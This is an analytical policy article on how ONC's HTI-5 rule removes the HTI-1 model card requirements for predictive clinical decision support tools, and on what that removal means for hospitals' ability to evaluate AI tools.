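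ONC finalized HTI-1 in January 2024, eight months before the final plan. The rule did not require developers to offer predictive DSIs, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But if they supplied one as part of certified software, they had to give users 31 facts about it, which ONC called source attributes.

A few of these facts were already required for ordinary decision support. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists them as the literature behind a tool, its developer, its funder and its revision dates. HTI-1 added, among other things, the tool's intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, and whether it used data on a patient's demographics or social circumstances. Developers had to write this in plain language and show it on screen or through a link. They also had to analyse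 and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. Like the plan, HTI-1 set no minimum accuracy.

A hospital's record system might include an alert that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs and laboratory results. Before switching it on, the hospital's safety committee could check the model's card to see who had built and funded the model, which patients it was meant for, what data it was trained on and how well it had performed in testing. If the card showed that the model was trained only on adults, the committee would know not to use it on the children's ward. If the card listed a detection rate of 80% of sepsis cases, the hospital could track its own cases for a few months to see whether the alert caught a similar share.

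Under the revised criterion that ONC proposed in December 2025, certified software would still have to let users activate predictive DSIs that work with certain data, such as medications, allergies and doctors' notes. The hospital could still switch on its sepsis alert, but the developer would no longer have to tell it anything about the model or manage the model's risks.

The removal also goes further than undoing HTI-1. ONC proposed to drop every source attribute requirement, including the older ones for simple rule-based tools, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule deletes the same paragraphs. Certification will then no longer require developers to name the study behind a vaccination reminder, which it required even before ONC wrote rules for predictive models.

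### From the 2025 AI plan to HTI-5

HHS continued with the same approach to AI for a few months after the final plan came out. On 10 January 2025, ten days before the Biden administration left office, it published its *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services, and Public Health*. This plan covered far more than health IT, including medical research, drug development and social services. One of its four goals was to promote trustworthy AI and its ethical and responsible use.

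On his first day, President Trump revoked two executive orders that ONC had cited when it finalized HTI-1, one on racial equity that also addressed bias in AI and one on the risks of AI. Three days later, he issued a new order requiring agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. ONC later acknowledged that it had proposed the model cards more than six months before the revoked AI order existed. It still counted their removal as compliance with the new order, because many of its assumptions and aims in HTI-1 had matched those of the old one.

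HHS set out its new approach in December 2025, when it published another AI strategy, mostly about its own use of AI, and asked the public how it could speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care. On 22 December it announced the HTI-5 proposal, according to Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program* (2025). ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven. One of the revisions would eliminate the model cards.

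Not all responses to the request for information favored less federal involvement. In June, Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector wanted HHS to coordinate its AI strategy across agencies, support governance and help evaluate AI tools. A model card was one way to help with evaluation, but respondents may have wanted more hands-on help, such as shared testing.

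ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. It had retreated a long way from its proposal:

| Certification criteria | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 34 | 14 |
| Revised | 7 | 7 |
| Unchanged | 19 | 39 |

ONC kept the privacy and security criteria, all of which it had proposed to remove, but dropped the model cards. Because ONC changed its mind on other parts of the proposal, its decision on AI looks deliberate.

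Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and three of its amendments on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Until then, developers are still formally required to give hospitals the model cards. ONC relaxed enforcement of other parts of HTI-1 during 2025. The policies listed in Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability* concern performance reporting, testing, and the assurances and attestations that developers give ONC. The list does not mention model cards, but one of those assurances is that developers will keep the cards up to date, so ONC may already be enforcing that duty less strictly.

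### ONC's reasons and the objections

ONC's main argument was that nobody seemed to use the cards. ONC wrote in the proposal that it had no public evidence "that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to read the cards during care.

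This evidence is thin. ONC cited an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, written little more than three months after the requirement began. The association's members had to build the cards and had an interest in getting rid of them. Hospitals do not normally publish records of who opened which screen, so the lack of public evidence is not a good indication of how much the cards are used. ONC could have asked developers for access logs or surveyed hospital committees. The plan's own measure would not have shown whether anyone read the cards, because it tracks only whether the information is available.

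Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some objected that ONC was considering the wrong readers, because the cards were for the people who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software. A committee deciding whether to approve a sepsis alert has reason to read about its training data, even if the nurse who receives the alert does not. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement. The objection is strong because a card can be useful before a purchase even if no one opens it again. It would be stronger if hospitals had given examples of tools they rejected because of a card.

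ONC's next reason was cost. HTI-1 applied to predictive tools that used any element of USCDI, the common list of health data, and developers complained that supporting every element was expensive and of doubtful value. ONC gave the example of a patient's phone number, which is unlikely to help a model make predictions. This is a fair criticism of HTI-1's scope, but ONC also proposed to shorten the list of data, which would have solved the problem without changing the model cards.

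Pennic puts the savings from the final rule at $1.55 billion in present value, or $108.1 million a year from 2027. That figure covers the whole rule and doesn't show what the model cards cost. The estimate for the proposed rule was almost the same, $1.53 billion, although the proposal would have removed 20 more criteria. Either those 20 criteria cost developers very little or ONC changed its method between the two estimates.

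When ONC issued HTI-1, it estimated that transparency would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. In the HTI-5 proposal, ONC said it understood that the benefits were "not being realized" and that it knew of no research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' choice of AI. But hospitals had had the cards for less than a year. They may review a tool only when they buy or renew it, so even a successful policy might have produced few results by then.

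ONC also predicted that removing criteria would not change how developers build their products, because the products already have these functions and customers want them. That is hard to reconcile with the promised savings, which depend on developers doing less work. The prediction is also less convincing for model cards than for most functions. A finished screen can stay in the software with little upkeep, but a developer has to rewrite the model card whenever it retrains the model. An outdated card could be worse than none if a hospital relies on accuracy figures for a version it no longer runs.

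Developers had a stronger argument, which was about fairness. HTI-1 covered companies that sold certified health record systems but not other technology companies with similar tools, which the EHR Association called "simply unacceptable". ONC agreed that it lacked the power to treat similar products alike. Mark Sendak had pointed out this gap when ONC was drafting the plan, but he wanted the government to fill it. ONC has instead made the treatment equal by removing the duty from the companies that HTI-1 covered.

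The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule in general terms on the day of its release, saying that several of the changes would help both developers and the providers who use their software. It did not mention AI.

ONC's last answer to its critics was that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care cover the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic replies that many of the decision support tools inside medical records are not subject to the FDA's device review. For those tools, the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left. That rule can apply to a sepsis alert that works worse for Black patients, but it was not written to address an alert that works badly for all patients.

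### Can hospitals check the tools themselves?

After December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking at purchase and at every model update, and recording how often staff override an alert. A large hospital group can probably insist on such terms, but a rural hospital with only one possible supplier has less bargaining power and is less likely to have anyone who can test a model.

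The best evidence on how many hospitals do such testing comes from surveys. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed the answers of 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from the developer of their record system, the kind of company HTI-1 was aimed at. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals were therefore using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally.

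Hospitals were more likely to run these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. The hospitals that test least therefore tend to have the least money and expertise, and they would have had the most use for information from the developer.

ONC's own analysis of the 2024 survey found higher rates, with about four in five hospitals using predictive AI evaluating it for accuracy and about three in four for bias. Some of the increase may be real, but the two analyses may have defined evaluation differently. Both rely on hospitals' own reports, in which a single quick test can count as much as continuous monitoring. Hospitals also answered both surveys before developers had to supply the model cards, so the results cannot show whether the cards made a difference. There appears to be no published survey of hospitals' use of the cards that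 would support or contradict ONC's position.

A Medicare pilot called WISeR offers some indirect evidence on the value of having clinicians check AI decisions. Companies in the pilot use AI to help decide whether Medicare will approve certain treatments in advance. Citing records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases. The reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. Officials also sent compliance demands to four of the six companies within three months.

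The companies earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests, and Nonalgorithmic describes this as the kind of fact model cards were meant to reveal. HTI-1 did require the cards to name a tool's funder, but it applied only to tools inside certified software, and these tools probably weren't. The approval figures are better evidence of the need to monitor tools in use, since a developer's card would not have included the results of someone else's review. Hospitals will now have to do that monitoring with no federal requirement that developers help.

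### The plan's present status

As of early December 2026, there is no known notice that HHS has withdrawn, revised or replaced the health IT plan. The plan still commits ONC to increasing transparency about the data behind decision support, but ONC has removed its strongest tool for doing so. In the HTI-5 proposal, ONC said that telling people how an AI application was "designed, developed, tested, evaluated, and should be used" may not bring the benefits it had expected. The plan uses nearly the same phrase in its measure of progress.

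Similarly, no known report to Congress or published benchmark still tracks the measure. ONC could continue to count the developers who voluntarily publish model cards, but without a list of facts that a card must include, it would have to decide what qualifies as one.

The final rule also restores ONC's older name in the regulations for the TEFCA network and changes the term for AI. In the proposal, ONC looked forward to "artificial intelligence (AI)" tools that combine modern data interfaces with language models; the final rule calls them "super intelligence (SI)" tools. The rest of the sentence describes the same software, so the new term does not mean that ONC has begun to regulate a more powerful kind of system.

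Policy has moved furthest from the plan on equity. The executive order on racial equity that supported HTI-1 has been rescinded, and ONC has stopped enforcing some of the data requirements that would help developers compare results between groups of patients. In HTI-5, ONC also proposed removing a criterion for software that sorts a clinic's quality results by characteristics such as age, language or education. The criterion was originally meant in part to help identify health disparities. ONC said it recognized the function's value, but only 71 certified products offered it, compared with 340 that offered other functions for measuring quality.

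Under the nondiscrimination rule, which ONC points to, hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But from 28 December, the developer of a tool such as a sepsis alert will no longer have to state in its model card whether the model uses such data.
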